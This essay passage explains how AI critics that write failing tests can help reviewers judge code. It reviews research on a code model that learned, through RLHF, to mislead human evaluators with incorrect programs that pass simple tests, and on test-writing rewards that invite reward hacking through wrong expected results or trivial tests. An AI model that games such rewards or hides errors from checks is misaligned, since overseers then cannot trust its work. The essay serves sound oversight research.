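Without such help, reviewers have to think of both the inputs and the expected results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people in this position, using small models that are long out of date.

The researchers first trained a coding model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a collection of hard programming problems, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They wanted to reward programs that people would approve, but they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different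 people's verdicts.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The programs covered 250 problems. The students had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

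The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both times. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

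The choice of reward seems to have mattered, since the model's incorrect answers misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They tried to replicate one of the study's other experiments, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The original setup cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the stories. After they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model earning more reward while getting worse at the task.

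Chandna and colleagues found that the programming experiment's setup had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and tightly limited program length. They think faults like these probably inflated the results. But they didn't repeat the programming training or the human evaluation, and nobody else appears to have published a replication of either. The evidence for the increase in wrong verdicts on programs therefore still comes from ten evaluators, and the true size of the increase is uncertain.

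These evaluators did not get a failing test from a critic. A valid test would have supplied the input they failed to think of, but the problems were hard enough that they might not have been able to confirm the test's expected result.

### Training a critic to write failing tests

If developers trained a critic on people's approval of its tests, it might learn to write tests that only look convincing. Researchers have mostly avoided this by basing the reward on what happens when the tests run. The simplest such reward pays for any failure:

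*reward = 1 if the program's result for x ≠ y, otherwise 0*

Here *x* is the test's input and *y* its expected result. A model can earn this reward by getting *y* wrong. If a coin program correctly returns 4 for 5p, a test that expects 5 will fail and earn the full reward. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward like this invites reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended job.

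Paying only for correct expected results has the opposite problem. A model can earn that reward with trivial tests, such as one confirming that there is one way to make 1p. Xu and colleagues therefore wanted both conditions:

*reward = 1 if the trusted program's result for x = y and the faulty program's result for x ≠ y, otherwise 0*

This requires a trusted program for every training problem. Xu and colleagues started with 25,433 contest problems and kept only the 6,318 that had enough tests and at least one solution that passed them all. Their smallest model wrote so few valid failing tests at first that it went long periods with almost no reward, which left it little to learn from. They solved this by rewarding only correct expected results until about 75% of the tests had them, then also requiring the tests to make a faulty program fail.

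Li and colleagues compared different rewards directly. Their trusted programs checked the expected results, and they measured how often each trained model produced a valid failing test:

| What earned the reward | Expected result correct | Input exposes the bug | Valid failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result and bug-exposing input, scored separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Valid failing test only | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
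| All the components together | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

When the model could earn credit for an input without giving the correct expected result, it found more inputs that exposed bugs but made many more mistakes about what the program should return. The share of valid failing tests stayed near 30% regardless of the reward.

To get past this limit, Li and colleagues added a second model that supplied new faulty programs, chosen because they passed the test writer's current tests. With a 7B model, this raised the share of valid failing tests from 34.0% to 37.0%, up from 14.4% before any training. On the hardest third of the bugs, the share was 21.1%.

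The same trained model gave the correct expected result in 74.4% of its tests. Accuracy matters most when the code has no bug, because a test with a wrong expected result always fails on a correct program. If the model were equally accurate on correct code, about a quarter of its tests would falsely report a bug. Every program it trained on was faulty, so its training did little to discourage such false reports.

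Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Code-A1* that if a single model writes both programs and tests and can see the program it is testing, it may write trivial tests that its own program will pass, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They therefore train two models with opposing goals and check the tests' expected results against a trusted program. Half of the test writer's reward depends on whether its tests are valid and half on how hard they are to pass. The researchers say that too much weight on validity would encourage trivial tests, and too little would risk invalid ones.

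Wang, Yang and colleagues' system, CURE, does without trusted programs but still needs trusted tests, which it uses to sort a model's solutions into correct and incorrect ones. If a new test passes all the correct solutions, it earns a point for each incorrect solution it rejects. If it rejects even one correct solution, it loses a point for each incorrect solution it lets through. Suppose there are two correct solutions and three incorrect ones:

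| The new test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes both correct solutions and rejects two incorrect ones | +2 |
| Passes everything | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 |
| Rejects a correct solution and passes two incorrect ones | −2 |

A test with an absurd expected result rejects everything, so it earns no more than a trivial test, but it doesn't lose points either.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that CURE still needs trusted references even though it has no trusted programs. *ACE* (2026) goes further and trains a model to write inputs without expected results, judging them only by how programs behave when run on them. This prevents wrong expected results, but a reviewer who received such an input would still need an oracle to tell whether the program's output was correct.

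None of these rewards favours inputs that people can easily check, so a critic trained this way may write valid tests that are of little use to someone who can't follow the code. Developers could add a reward for short inputs or for expected results that people can confirm, although rewarding confirmable results would bring human approval back into the training.

### Errors that appear on one rare input

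If a critic reports no failing test, a reviewer who can't follow the code has little else to go on. How reassuring this is depends on how easily a buggy program could have passed. Let *b* be the chance, before testing, that the program has a bug, and let *m* be the chance that a program with such a bug passes all the tests. If the tests are valid, a correct program always passes, so:

*chance of a bug after the tests pass = b × m / (b × m + 1 − b)*

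Suppose a function accepts any 32-bit whole number, and the reviewer suspects it gives a wrong answer for exactly one of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. A million random tests have only a 0.02% chance of including that input. If the reviewer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the bug existed, a million passing tests should lower that only to 9.998%. The same tests would almost certainly expose a bug that affected one input in 1,000.

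Even this calculation can be too optimistic, because it assumes that where the bug is has nothing to do with what the tests check. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training removed the errors that simple tests catch and left others. Suppose half of all programs are wrong, and wrong programs pass a reviewer's tests 20% of the time. A program that passes then has a 17% chance of being wrong. If training raises the pass rate of wrong programs to 80%, that chance rises to 44%, even though the reviewer sees the same test results. If somebody deliberately hid an error where the usual tests wouldn't find it, passing those tests would be almost no evidence that the program is correct.

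Reading the code can be much more effective than testing when the tests don't cover the inputs that fail. A calendar function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100. Tests on dates within 50 years of today would all pass, but someone who can read the function and knows the rule for century years would spot the mistake at once.

A reviewer who can't read the function could ask the critic to compare it with a trusted calendar for every year from 1901 to 2100. That takes only 200 tests and would expose the bug. The critic should therefore report which inputs it tried and how it chose them.
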